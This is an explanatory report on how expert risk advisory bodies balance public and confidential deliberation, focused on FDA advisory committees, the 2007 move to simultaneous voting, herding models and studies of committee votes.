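# Public and Confidential Deliberation in Expert Risk Advisory Bodies

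## What an advisory body can publish and what it can keep back

An advisory body is a panel of experts that makes recommendations to the officials or ministers who decide. Governments consult such panels on drug safety, epidemics, research on dangerous microbes and, more recently, artificial intelligence, and must decide how much of each panel's work to make public. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, has its advisers vote in public and reads each name and vote into the record. By contrast, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the British government in a crisis, did not publish its minutes in early 2020 as Covid-19 spread.

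Most panels fall somewhere between, because a government can open one part of a panel's work and close another. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, now part of the U.S. Code (2024), governs most panels that advise US agencies. The FDA has its own, more detailed rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), and those on meetings are still in the official online edition, the eCFR. British committees work under the government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021). That code is guidance, and it fits SAGE only loosely because SAGE's participants change with the emergency. The US National Academy of Sciences, an independent society whose committees write reports for federal agencies, follows lighter rules in the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*.

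### Seven things to open or close

| | FDA committees | UK scientific committees | National Academy committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' names | Public, with CVs | Public | Public, with short biographies; outsiders may comment on appointments |
| Members' interests | Waivers for members with conflicts are public | Public register | Public where the Academy cannot avoid a conflict |
| The meeting | Open, except for portions the agency closes for stated reasons | Private, unless the committee chooses to meet in public | Open when outsiders give evidence; otherwise may be private |
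| Votes | Public, with names; nothing from closed sessions, not even the count | No names, unless a member in the majority or minority asks | No rule |
| Reasons | Transcript of open portions; minutes without names for closed deliberations | Minutes without names, including dissent | Brief summary of topics and materials |
| Evidence | Public when members receive it, apart from exempt material | Supporting papers, unless there is a reason to withhold them | Written material from outsiders, apart from exempt material |
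| Final advice | May stay confidential until the agency acts | Public when the government receives it, or soon after | Public report, or an abridged version |

The American and British rules are nearly opposite. An FDA committee deliberates in public, but the agency may withhold the committee's formal report while officials are still considering it. A British committee usually deliberates in private, but its advice should normally be published as soon as the department receives it. The FDA's exception matters less than it may seem, because anyone who watched an open meeting already knows how the members voted.

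Closed sessions can still be recorded. The FDA makes a transcript or recording of its closed sessions, keeps it confidential and is not allowed to erase it, so a later inquiry could, in principle, find out who argued what.

### When, and to whom

Advisory bodies can release their records at any point from before a meeting to decades after it. Papers for FDA committees become public when members get them, so critics can read the same file before the discussion starts. British committees that meet rarely should have a procedure for publishing minutes within three months. The US Federal Reserve releases transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years, and the European Central Bank set a 30-year delay for the minutes of governing council meetings held before 2015.

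Delaying publication removes some reasons for secrecy but not others. After five years a transcript can hardly move markets, but it can still affect the speaker's reputation. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, a study of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) therefore treat members' career concerns as the main way such late publication could change their behavior.

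Disclosure can be limited to certain people or institutions. Under the 1972 Act, an agency must file each committee's charter with the committees of Congress that oversee the agency, and the government's chief auditor may examine records of the committee's money and activities. At FDA sessions that deal with trade secrets, members who represent consumers may attend if they hold a special government appointment, but members who represent industry are not on the list of permitted attendees because some might work for a competitor. To guard against favoritism, officials who knowingly admit someone not on the list to a closed session must admit anyone who wants to come.

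A government can also disclose that it is withholding something. The FDA must announce its reasons for closing part of a meeting, and a US committee that closes a session must issue a summary of its activities at least once a year. British committees should rarely ask members to sign non-disclosure agreements, and when they do, they should publish a register showing how many agreements they use.

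### What openness is for

The 1972 Act requires Congress, when it sets up a committee, to guard against improper influence on the committee's advice by the appointing authority or "any special interest". Careful selection alone can't easily prevent this, because the people who know most about a drug or a chemical have often taken research money from its maker. Under the British code, members should ask themselves whether the public would reasonably think an interest might sway them. They declare any such interest, the secretariat publishes it, and a member with a conflict leaves the discussion.

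This argument supports publishing members' names and interests, but publishing their votes needs a further justification. The FDA gives one in *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), which rejects secret ballots on the ground that the public should be able to connect each expert opinion with the expert who holds it. Without that link, an outsider can see that a member had a conflict of interest but not how the member voted.

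To find a panel's mistakes, other scientists need the evidence and the reasoning but not the names. The British code accordingly calls for final advice detailed enough for other experts to evaluate the committee's judgement. Under the code, ministers may also observe meetings, and the minutes should record what they contributed so that the public can trust that the science stayed free of politics. But minutes full of disagreement or ministerial interventions could instead reduce that trust.

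The last argument is about effort. Economists call it the discipline effect: members prepare and argue better because other people will see what they contribute. Hansen and colleagues draw here on a model by the economist Bengt Holmström. An expert chooses how much effort, *a*, to put into the work. Nobody can observe the effort directly, but it improves the expert's output, and outsiders judge the expert's ability from that output. The expert then works up to the point where

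g′(a) = β·p/(k + p) + β²·p/(k + 2p) + β³·p/(k + 3p) + …

The left side is the burden on the expert of a little more effort. On the right, *p* is how precisely outsiders can see the expert's output, *k* is how much they already know about the expert's ability, and *β*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the expert cares about the next period compared with this one. Publication raises *p*, which makes every term on the right larger, so effort increases. For an expert with a long record, *k* is large and the terms are small, because new output does little to change outsiders' view of the expert's ability. Hansen and colleagues therefore expect publication to change the behavior of newcomers most.

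### What confidentiality is for

The usual defense of closed meetings is that members speak more candidly in them, sharing doubts, dissent and unfinished thoughts. The *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* presumes openness but also reminds chairs that members must be able to speak "fully and frankly". Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, made the argument at more length to a committee of the House of Representatives in 1993. He said that members tried out many ideas that the group went on to reject, and that many changed their views as they listened. He feared that if they had to worry about seeing half-formed notions in print, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Greenspan was defending his own institution's practice with a prediction, not data, and his committee sets interest rates itself, whereas an advisory panel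 leaves the decision to others. Still, his point about changing one's mind also applies to advisers, because a first opinion is harder to abandon when it is on the record under the expert's own name.

British committees compromise by publishing minutes that don't attribute views to named members. Readers learn what the disagreement was about and how the committee settled it, but not who first held the rejected view. Whether that is enough depends on whether one expects a panel to speak collectively or as individuals. Under the British code, a committee has a collective view, which members should support once it is settled. The FDA treats its advisers more like expert witnesses, each answerable for an opinion, and any voting member may file a separate report.

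Confidentiality can also protect members from lobbying and threats. The British code lists physical and online risks, and the disclosure of personal details, among the subjects to cover with new members at the start. But a body can protect members without keeping their names secret. The names of FDA committee members are public, but anyone sending a committee written information must send it to an official, who passes it on, rather than directly to a member. This leaves a record of what was sent.

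The FDA can close part of an advisory committee meeting, but never all of it, to protect information that belongs to others, such as manufacturing details useful to a drug company's rivals or the medical files of trial patients. The closed part must be as short as possible. If the company can summarize the data without revealing what is protected, it must present the summary in public. The FDA may also close a session on its own unfinished drafts, but only if releasing them early would significantly impede its planned action.

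### Two kinds of conformity

People on both sides of the argument about openness worry that experts will conform, but they often mean different things by it. Conforming can mean following colleagues whose votes an expert has already heard, or trying to please an audience.

The first, herding, means voting against one's own assessment because of how earlier voters voted. It can happen even when no one is afraid to dissent. Suppose eleven experts must vote yes or no on a question where, beforehand, either answer is equally likely to be right. Each has studied the file alone and reached a view with a two-in-three chance of being correct. They vote aloud in turn, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced sticks with her own view. The first two vote yes. The third had concluded no, but two assessments in favor outweigh one against, so she sensibly votes yes. She would have voted yes whatever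 she had concluded, so the fourth learns nothing from her vote and also votes yes, as does everyone after. The vote is 11–0 but reflects the assessments of only two people. Over many such questions, a majority of eleven experts would be right about 88 percent of the time if they voted simultaneously and about 80 percent of the time if they voted in turn.

The example leaves out the discussion that real panels have before they vote. If members have already shared their reasons, an earlier vote gives later voters less new information. The FDA asks chairs to draw out every view before the vote for a similar reason, and its 2008 guidance recommends that members vote simultaneously and give names and explanations afterwards.

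Experts play to an audience to protect or improve their reputations. The conformity effect is the tendency to say what others say in order to protect one's reputation with colleagues or an audience. In the theory that Hansen and colleagues review, experts who are unsure of their own ability stay close to the group, because being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong with others. Experts who are confident of their ability may instead exaggerate or take a contrary line to look clever. Publicity strengthens whichever tendency is present, so a panel under public scrutiny could produce too much dissent as well as too little.

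Closing meetings to the public and having members vote simultaneously mostly address different problems. Closing a meeting does not prevent herding, because members who vote in turn still hear the earlier votes. Nor does it stop a junior member from worrying about what senior members will think. Simultaneous voting prevents members from copying votes, but a member who wants to please the audience already knows what it wants, and officials will read her vote aloud shortly afterwards. Herding and public pressure can also reinforce each other. The FDA worried about voting in turn partly because it happened "in full view of a passionate public", which might make a visible trend harder to resist.

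### Information that is dangerous to publish

A last reason for confidentiality is that the information itself can be dangerous, however experts behave. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Three of its types matter most to an advisory body. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a skilled person could develop without further help. For example, other countries learned from the mere demonstration of a nuclear bomb that the effort to build one could succeed. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that was already public but little noticed.

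Ordinary closed sessions work well for hazardous data, such as a genetic sequence, because a panel can put the data in an unreleased annex and publish everything else. Ideas are harder to contain because the conclusion itself may reveal them. Advice to restrict an experiment, for example, suggests that the experiment works. Attention hazards conflict with the rules that make secrecy accountable. A responsible agency should give public notice that a panel will meet in private to discuss a trade secret, but the same notice about a particular microbe could tell an attacker where to look. The British code touches on this problem when it asks committees handling confidential cases to consider the sensitivity of the "fact of" a case as well as its details.

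Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, because the benefits of the information are so much larger. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention to the information, since an adversary may infer that a secret is worth having. He warned, too, that restrictions on information have often served the people who have access to it. This warning applies strongly to expert panels, because the members who have seen the evidence are usually the only ones who can say whether it was too dangerous to publish. The rules for the National Academy give outsiders some basis for judgment. When the Academy cannot release a report in full, it must publish an abridged version. It must also name the principal outside reviewers who read the draft.

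## FDA advisory committees and the 2007 change to simultaneous voting

The FDA's advisory committees do more of their work in public than most expert panels. The agency has about 30 committees and has used them systematically since 1972, mainly when the evidence on a product is hard to interpret or the product is controversial. A typical drug committee has eleven voting members, including one consumer representative, with terms of up to four years. It may also include a nonvoting representative of the drug industry. The FDA can add specialists as temporary voting members for each meeting. At 88 meetings between 2017 and 2021, 658 participants were temporary members and 657 were permanent, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*.

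### A committee day

On July 30, 2026, an FDA committee met in Maryland to discuss RP1, Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma, which the FDA had already refused to approve twice. Anyone could watch online, and Rao (2026) described the meeting in *The FDA AdComm Reboot*, a post on an FDA law blog.

Members receive briefing papers before such a meeting, and these should include the questions they will vote on. The meeting opens with presentations by FDA staff and the company, who each analyze the same data. In the RP1 trial, every patient also received an established drug, nivolumab, so nobody could be sure which of the two had worked. Replimune calculated that tumors had responded in 33.6 percent of patients, while FDA staff, using stricter assumptions, calculated 15.7 percent.

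Registered members of the public then speak, and the committee may question them. At the RP1 meeting, patients and caregivers described what the disease had done to them. After that, only committee members take part in the discussion, although the audience stays. The members work through the FDA's questions, usually two to six, and vote yes, no or abstain on some of them. The committee supported RP1 by 10 votes to 3, and the FDA approved it a week later. Rao thinks the patients helped persuade the committee and then the agency.

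The FDA puts a full transcript of each meeting online within 90 days. Urfalino and Costa (2010) used these transcripts, which run to 300 to 500 pages, to reconstruct members' votes in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees*. The public record is less complete on the outside speakers, whom the FDA encourages but cannot require to declare financial interests. The Government Accountability Office's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) reports that 109 of 137 presentations by outside speakers included a declaration at 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids. Most of the speakers who made one had nothing to declare, but several said that the company whose drug was under review had paid for their travel or lodging.

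### The duty to meet in public

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires this openness. An agency that seeks collective advice from an outside group must normally announce each meeting 15 days ahead, publish the papers and let the public attend and comment. To close any part of a meeting, the head of the agency must give written reasons drawn from a list in the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976. The list includes classified defense information, as well as the company secrets and patient records that the FDA usually wants to protect.

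The FDA seldom closes its drug advisory committee meetings entirely to the public. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed 409 meetings held between 2010 and 2021. They could not classify the subject of two of them because the FDA had closed those meetings.

The FDA usually does what its committees recommend. By November 2022 its actions matched 262 of the 298 votes that Daval and colleagues could compare, or 88 percent. The FDA approved 97 percent of the new drugs that a committee had supported and a third of those that a committee had opposed. Approval typically took almost two years after a negative vote, against 74 days after a positive one, so in many cases the agency may have had new evidence. It rarely called the committee back to review the evidence. The best-known case in which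 the FDA went against its advisers is Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that it approved in 2021 although they had voted almost unanimously against it.

High agreement between committee votes and FDA decisions does not prove that the advice changed anything. Daval and colleagues point out that members may anticipate what the agency was going to do, or that the agency may assemble a committee likely to give the answer it wants. The obvious way to do that would be through temporary members, whom the FDA picks for each meeting. At the 88 meetings from 2017 to 2021, the majority among temporary members matched the FDA's later action 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for the majority among permanent members, a difference small enough to be chance.

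### Voting aloud

Until 2007, committee members voted one at a time, each stating their name and vote, often with a comment. This let members reconsider as they heard from others. At a meeting in 2003, a member answered "maybe" and asked to pass until the others had spoken. The chair agreed but warned that not everybody could pass. In 2006, another chair told members that they could change their votes after hearing everyone's reasons, and that doing so was not necessarily a sign of weakness. Members who voted late could also know whether their votes would affect the outcome. David Wofsy, who voted last on an arthritis drug in 2001, said he was fortunate to know that the count was 5 to 2 and his vote could not change the result.

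Two votes in February 2005 brought the committees under suspicion. Merck had withdrawn its painkiller Vioxx the year before because of the risk to patients' hearts, and 32 advisers met for three days to discuss Vioxx and two similar Pfizer drugs, Celebrex and Bextra. They voted 17 to 13, with two abstentions, to keep Bextra on the market and 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return. The *New York Times* then had the advisers' finances checked and reported that ten of them had ties to drug companies, mostly to Pfizer. Those ten had voted 9 to 1 in favor of both Bextra and Vioxx, and without their votes the committee would have rejected both drugs. The FDA did not follow the committee's advice. Within weeks it asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, and Vioxx never returned to the market.

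Most of the public argument was about money, but Urfalino and Costa found a different fault in the transcript. Four of the 17 yes votes for Vioxx came with conditions, such as a lower dose or "only for children", although the FDA had asked about the drug as a whole. Without the conditional votes, the count would have been 13 to 15 against Vioxx and 14 to 13 in favor of Bextra. Urfalino and Costa borrow a principle from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that votes can be added together only if everyone has voted on the same motion. They examined 38 votes that six committees took between January 2005 and July 2007, and found that conditional answers changed the outcome of only the Vioxx vote. The experts usually agreed so widely that a few ambiguous votes didn't matter.

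The Bextra vote also shows members giving way to pressure, though from a colleague's objection rather than from earlier votes. The committee voted on the drug twice. In the first round, eight members abstained and two gave no clear answer. One member then objected to the abstentions, saying that everyone had the same data and should be able to decide. In the second round, only two members abstained, and the votes against Bextra rose from 7 to 13.

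### The new procedure and its dates

Neither conflicts of interest nor muddled answers was the main reason the FDA gave for changing the vote. Its chief worry was herding, which it thought might be unconscious. It also thought that remarks made during a vote could shift the meaning of the question, so that later voters would be answering something else. Under the procedure that the FDA recommends, a vote goes as follows:

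1. The chair draws out the views of all members, including those who cannot vote.
2. The chair or an FDA official explains what the question means. The wording should not be leading, and should avoid double or triple negatives.
3. Discussion stops, and members vote at the same moment by raising hands, holding up cards or marking ballots.
4. Each member's name and vote go into the public record, read aloud.
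5. Members who wish to explain their votes do so.
6. If the question turns out to have been unclear, the chair may reword it and hold another vote.

In the early version of simultaneous voting, the chair asked for a show of hands for yes, then no, then abstain, so an undecided member could count the yes votes before choosing. Voting machines replaced raised hands in 2009 and prevented this.

Under simultaneous voting, members can no longer vote "a barely yes", as one did in 2003, and must put their reservations into the discussion or the explanation afterwards. In 1992 a member of an Institute of Medicine committee suggested that advisers score each question from one to nine to show how strongly they held their views. The rest of the committee was intrigued but found the idea "too novel and formalistic" and preferred yes-or-no votes, which force each expert to resolve the uncertainty. Urfalino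 and Costa think that separating the vote from the discussion mattered more than ending voting in turn, because the few changes of vote they could observe before 2007 followed other members' comments or a reopened discussion.

Sources differ on the date of the change, which matters when comparing votes before and after it. Urfalino and Costa put it at July 30, 2007, and other researchers at August 1. But the FDA did not issue its draft guidance until early November, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process* (2007) reported. Citeline's *On Your Mark, Get Set, Vote!* described a December 11 meeting of the heart and kidney drugs committee as a "trial run" of the newly announced procedure. The FDA issued the final guidance in August 2008.

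These dates fit together if some committees began voting simultaneously in the summer, before the FDA had proposed the procedure in writing, and others first tried it that winter. The practice would then have begun at the end of July 2007 and become settled policy in August 2008. A study that counts every meeting after July 2007 as simultaneous may therefore include a few at which members still voted in turn, which would tend to understate the effect of the change. The guidance has never been binding, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, which draws on interviews from 2024, still recommends that the FDA "eliminate sequential voting".

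The FDA and Congress dealt with conflicts of interest separately. A member with a financial conflict can take part only with an FDA waiver. A 2007 law capped the number of waivers, and Congress lifted the cap in 2012. In October 2007, the FDA also proposed that members publicly disclose any interest for which they had received a waiver. The FDA was unsure whether it could do without members who had conflicts. Consultants it hired found that members with more expertise were more likely to need waivers, and that many possible replacements would need them too.

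### Why the ballot is not secret

A secret ballot would have stopped members from copying earlier votes and protected them from pressure after the meeting. The FDA's guidance mentions secret voting in only one sentence, about linking each opinion to the expert who gave it, and Urfalino and Costa found no other mention in the agency's documents. The agency's critics did not ask for a secret ballot either, although they were the people most worried about drug companies' influence. Urfalino and Costa therefore infer four reasons why a public vote seemed obvious to everyone.

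The main argument rests on a distinction Bentham drew in 1791. He generally preferred open votes, because voters who must answer to public opinion are more likely to do their duty. But he thought secrecy better where a voter had more to fear from powerful individuals than to gain from public scrutiny. Secrecy would work only against some interests. A man who has sold his vote gets paid only if the buyer can see how he voted, so a secret ballot destroys the bargain. Bentham called this a factitious interest. Other voters have a natural interest, meaning they stand to gain from the result itself whether or not anyone knows how they voted, and secrecy does nothing to prevent this.

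Drug advisers have two kinds of financial tie to companies. A physician who runs trials for a company may fear losing the work after voting against its drug, and a secret ballot would remove that fear. But it would only hide the vote of a physician who owns the company's shares, because a shareholder profits from approval whether or not the vote is public. The FDA did not separate the two kinds when it screened members in 2008. It added up shares, consulting fees and contracts, and ordinarily refused a waiver if the total exceeded $50,000. Urfalino and Costa conclude that both the agency and its critics thought of every financial tie as the shareholder's kind, which a public vote can at least expose.

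Urfalino and Costa also point out that committees are often unanimous, and a secret ballot hides nothing when everyone votes the same way. All members agreed in 17 of the 38 votes they studied, and in 27 of 50 in an earlier study by Diana Zuckerman, a longtime critic of the FDA. Another explanation is that the committees exist partly to make the FDA's decisions credible. If members argued one way in public and voted another way in secret, people would suspect them of duplicity. Finally, the FDA treats a vote and the reasons for it as a single opinion. This is the only argument the agency itself has made, and Urfalino and Costa consider it the strongest.

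### How well the case against secrecy holds up

The argument that a secret ballot would hide members' reasons is weaker than it looks. Many members in the transcripts gave no reason for their votes, and those who did usually mentioned a single point without explaining why it outweighed the others. Most of the reasoning comes out in the discussion, which would still be public if the ballot were secret. The frequency of unanimous votes is also a poor objection to secrecy, because secrecy would protect members in divided votes, where a single vote can matter. Urfalino and Costa also concede that public voting may itself inflate the number of unanimous results.

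Bentham's distinction can be tested to some extent, because the votes are public. Genevieve Pham-Kanter did this in a 2014 study of votes from 1997 to 2011, one of the studies that GAO reviewed. Members whose only financial tie was to the company under review tended to favor it, especially if they sat on its advisory boards. Members who also had ties to its competitors did not lean this way. An advisory board seat looks more like the trial contract than the shares, since a company can drop an adviser who votes against it. That counts against treating every tie as a shareholder's interest. Urfalino and Costa respond that a relationship close enough to make a physician dependent on a company probably also creates real sympathy for it, which secrecy would not remove. They admit this is speculation, and voting records alone cannot show whether an adviser feared the company or liked it.

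Without named votes, Pham-Kanter could not have done her study, and the *New York Times* could not have found that ten advisers voted 9 to 1 for Vioxx. This seems to be the best argument for public votes. They may do little to stop a biased member from voting for a company, but they let outsiders find the pattern later.

Outsiders can do this only if they also know the members' interests, which the FDA discloses only in part. The agency posts its financial waivers, including the type and size of each interest, at least 15 days before the meeting. It does not publish the authorizations it gives to members who might merely appear partial, for instance because of a close relationship with someone involved. FDA officials say government ethics rules generally prohibit publishing them. The agency granted 123 such authorizations between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. GAO also found that the FDA relies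 on members to disclose their own interests, and that in 2019 it withdrew its public guidance on how it judges financial conflicts. It had not replaced the guidance by March 2026.

Bentham added the condition that the people watching should represent the general interest better than those trying to influence the voter. Consumer groups and journalists may do so, but the audience also includes patients whom a company has flown in. Even the committee members who represent patients and consumers may have indirect ties to industry. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that at some meetings more than half of these members had connections to organizations with industry funding, according to RAPS's *Study*. So public pressure on members can favor the company.

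The European Medicines Agency's committee for human medicines judges the same kinds of drug as the FDA's committees, but in private. Its members, most of whom work for national medicines agencies, try to reach a consensus and vote only if they fail. The agency later publishes minutes and a written assessment of the evidence, and members who disagree can attach their reasons under their own names. Urfalino and Costa draw a similar contrast between the FDA's committees and the US Supreme Court, whose judges deliberate in private but must write down their reasoning at length. Readers of a European assessment get a worked-out argument, which no FDA committee has to produce, but they cannot see how the members came to agree or whether anyone gave way under pressure.

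### Fewer votes, and panels of another kind

By 2024 the FDA's leaders were questioning whether committees needed to vote. Robert Califf, then the commissioner, said in interviews that votes could be useful but were not necessary at every meeting, and he had once suggested that committees might do better to discuss products without voting. But when the Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 current and former members that year, 87 percent gave voting the highest score for importance, though they may overrate it because they have been asked to vote themselves.

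Meetings were already becoming rare. Daval and colleagues counted 50 in 2012 and 18 in 2021. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the number fell further, to seven by September, compared with 22 in the same months of 2024, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug center, said he would like to stop holding meetings on individual drugs. He argued that they took a lot of work and were redundant now that the agency was publishing its letters explaining why it had declined to approve drugs. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that the public learns from those letters only what the agency has already decided, while meetings let outsiders comment beforehand.

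The FDA also went against its committees more often in 2025, on three of seven votes, compared with 16 percent of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend.

Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, preferred what he called expert panels, and convened five in 2025. At the July panel on hormone therapy for menopause, members presented their own views in turn. They did not deliberate on questions from the FDA or make a joint recommendation, and Zuckerman, who attended, said the public had no chance to review the materials or comment on them. Makary later removed the prominent safety warnings from hormone products and said the decision was "based on" the panel. Inside Health Policy's *FDA To Proceed With 'Expert Panels' Amid HRT Conflict Concerns* (2025) reports that he called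 the regular committees bureaucratic, long and often conflicted, and that health researchers said almost all members of his hormone panel stood to gain financially from the change to the warnings.

The FDA says that the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to these panels. It relies on a 1993 federal appeals court ruling that the Act covers people who give advice as a group but not a collection of individuals. The FDA's website accordingly says that individual experts on a panel may offer recommendations. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* that Daval and the physician Aaron Kesselheim call this exploiting a loophole. They think a court could well find that the panels are, in effect, advisory committees. Kanter, who was not involved in their article, agrees that the panels are probably unlawful but doubts that anyone has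 enough to gain from suing. If the FDA is right, an agency can avoid the Act's openness requirements by ensuring that its experts never deliberate together.

Makary resigned in 2026, and in July the regular committees resumed reviewing contested products. The day before the RP1 meeting, members voted 9 to 3 that the company Capricor had not shown substantial evidence that its treatment works against heart disease in patients with muscular dystrophy. Rao wrote that the two meetings had restored much-needed transparency about the agency's thinking.

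A meeting on peptides the week before was less reassuring. The peptides are unapproved drugs popular with followers of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. Members narrowly recommended wider use of four of them despite thin evidence that they are safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). The members included people who promote peptides (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*), and FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest. Public voting cannot prevent such appointments, because the health secretary and the commissioner may appoint members directly. In September the FDA began recruiting for vacancies across its committees. On November 30 Kennedy named Sara Brenner acting commissioner, and some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest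 of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

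## What the FDA's change did to votes, discussion and drug safety

The FDA based its case against voting in turn on economic theory. Its 2008 guidance cites Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and Steven Callander's *Bandwagons and Momentum in Sequential Voting* (2007). Researchers have since used the committees' transcripts to study whether members had been herding and whether the advice improved once they stopped voting in turn.

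### How two votes can settle eleven

In the earlier example, eleven experts vote yes or no in turn, and either answer is equally likely beforehand. Suppose each expert's private signal, the conclusion she has drawn from the evidence on her own, is right 70 percent of the time. As before, an expert who finds the odds even follows her own signal.

The first expert votes according to her signal. If she votes yes, anyone listening now puts the odds on yes at 7 to 3. If the second expert's signal is no, it cancels the first vote, the odds are even again, and she votes no. If her signal is yes, she votes yes, so her vote reveals her signal in either case.

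If the first two experts both vote yes, their signals put the odds on yes at 7² to 3², or 49 to 9. Even if the third expert's signal is no, the odds are still 7 to 3 in favor of yes, so she votes yes whatever her signal. Her vote therefore adds no information. Everyone after her faces the same 49 to 9 odds and also votes yes, so nine of the eleven signals never affect the count.

If the first two votes are split, the odds return to even and the next two experts are in the position of the first two. The panel therefore goes on in pairs until a pair agrees. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.49 and wrong with probability 0.09, and they split with probability 0.42. The majority ends up wrong if the first pair to agree is wrong, or if all five pairs split and the eleventh expert is wrong:

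0.09 × (1 + 0.42 + 0.42² + 0.42³ + 0.42⁴) + 0.42⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 0.157

When the eleven experts vote in turn, the majority is wrong about 16 percent of the time. When they all vote at once, it is wrong only if six or more signals are wrong, which happens about 8 percent of the time. Voting in turn also makes the panel look much surer than it is. The vote is unanimous whenever the first two experts agree, so 58 percent of votes are unanimous, compared with 2 percent when everyone votes at once.

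These figures assume that the experts do not talk before they vote, which is the example's biggest simplification. If they shared their signals first, they would all know the full count and would be wrong about 8 percent of the time under either procedure. Real discussion falls somewhere between full sharing and silence.

The example also treats the experts' mistakes as independent, although committee members read the same briefing papers and often share the same training. Broniatowski (2010), in *A Method for Analysis of Expert Committee Decision-Making*, studied transcripts of 37 meetings of the FDA's panel on heart devices and found that members from the same medical specialty tended to use similar language, and that members who used similar language tended to vote alike. Eleven such votes carry less information than eleven independent ones, whatever the voting procedure. Finally, real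 experts differ in how sure they are, and someone with very strong evidence would not abandon it after hearing two votes.

### How often members followed earlier votes

In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) tried to count the votes that herding had changed. They collected 10,466 individual votes on 813 questions from transcripts of meetings between 1996 and 2014. Members voted in turn on 375 of the questions and simultaneously on the other 438.

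Under the old procedure, members voted in seating order, and the chair and the committee's executive secretary decided where they sat. Newham and Midjord found no connection between when members voted and characteristics such as education, so late voters do not seem to have been a different kind of expert from early voters. Members did not always want to go first. When a committee voted on Vioxx in 1999, the member the chair called on first answered, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

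Committees were unanimous on 48 percent of the questions when they voted in turn and on 29 percent when they voted simultaneously. That difference alone doesn't prove herding, because the drugs under review might also have changed, and a clearly good drug will win every vote under any procedure. Newham and Midjord therefore built a structural model, a set of equations for how an expert arrives at a vote, and found the parameter values that best fit the votes in the transcripts.

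In the model, each expert has a private reading of the evidence between 0 and 1, with higher numbers favoring yes. She votes yes if her reading is above a cutoff:

cutoff = 1/2 + (π − μ) / (2τ(π + μ − 2πμ))

Here *μ* is how likely an expert thinks it is, before considering her own reading, that yes is the right answer. *π* is how sure she must be before she votes yes, and *τ* is how reliable the readings are. Some experts ignore the votes they hear and keep their initial *μ*. Others, the herd types, revise *μ* after each vote, which moves their cutoff. In the model, a herd vote is one that this shift reverses.

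Newham and Midjord estimate *π* at 0.58, so members are slightly cautious, and *τ* at 1.26, so a reading points the wrong way about 20 percent of the time. With these values and even starting odds, the first voter says yes if her reading is above 0.56. A herd type who votes second, after hearing one yes, needs a reading of only about 0.27. With a reading of 0.4, she would vote no if she went first but yes after hearing that vote.

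By this estimate, about half of the members were herd types, meaning they were willing to follow others. Only about 9 percent of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, because herd types often heard votes that agreed with their own reading or had a reading strong enough to outweigh them. Temporary members were more likely to be herd types than regular members (55 percent against 38 percent). Inexperience may be the reason, since people at their first meeting were also more likely to vote with the majority so far. Patient representatives were the least likely to be swayed.

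These estimates rely on the simultaneous votes, in which nobody can herd, to show how reliable and cautious the experts are on their own. The exact order of yes and no votes in the older meetings then shows how much earlier votes influenced later ones. This works only if experts were equally well informed when they voted under both procedures. If the change also altered the discussion, the estimated herding may include some of the effect of discussion.

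Newham and Midjord also calculate that simultaneous voting gives a committee a better chance of reaching the correct assessment, especially when the evidence is unclear, which is often why the FDA calls a committee. But they had no independent record of which answers were correct. Their model rates experts as more reliable if they often vote with the majority, so it would count a mistake shared by the whole panel as evidence of reliability. The result depends on these estimates and does not measure what happened to patients who took the drugs.

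When Newham and Midjord simulated votes using their estimates, unanimous results were 14 to 17 percentage points more common when members voted in turn than when they voted simultaneously. The gap in the real votes was 19 points, so herding on the scale they estimated could account for most of the fall in unanimity.

### Whether members talked differently

Other researchers have since argued that discussion explains much of the same fall. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, uses transcripts of 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016, at which committees voted on 1,091 questions about particular drugs and devices. Unanimous votes fell from about 45 percent before August 2007 to 26 percent afterwards. After adjusting for changes in the products and in the committees' membership, the researchers estimate that the probability of a unanimous vote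 fell from 44.5 to 32.1 percent.

One theory is that the voting procedure affects how much members ask each other before the vote. Drawing out what a colleague knows takes effort and can be awkward, and groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows. A member who expects to hear other people's votes and reasons before her own turn can avoid asking. If everyone votes at once, she has to find out what her colleagues think during the discussion.

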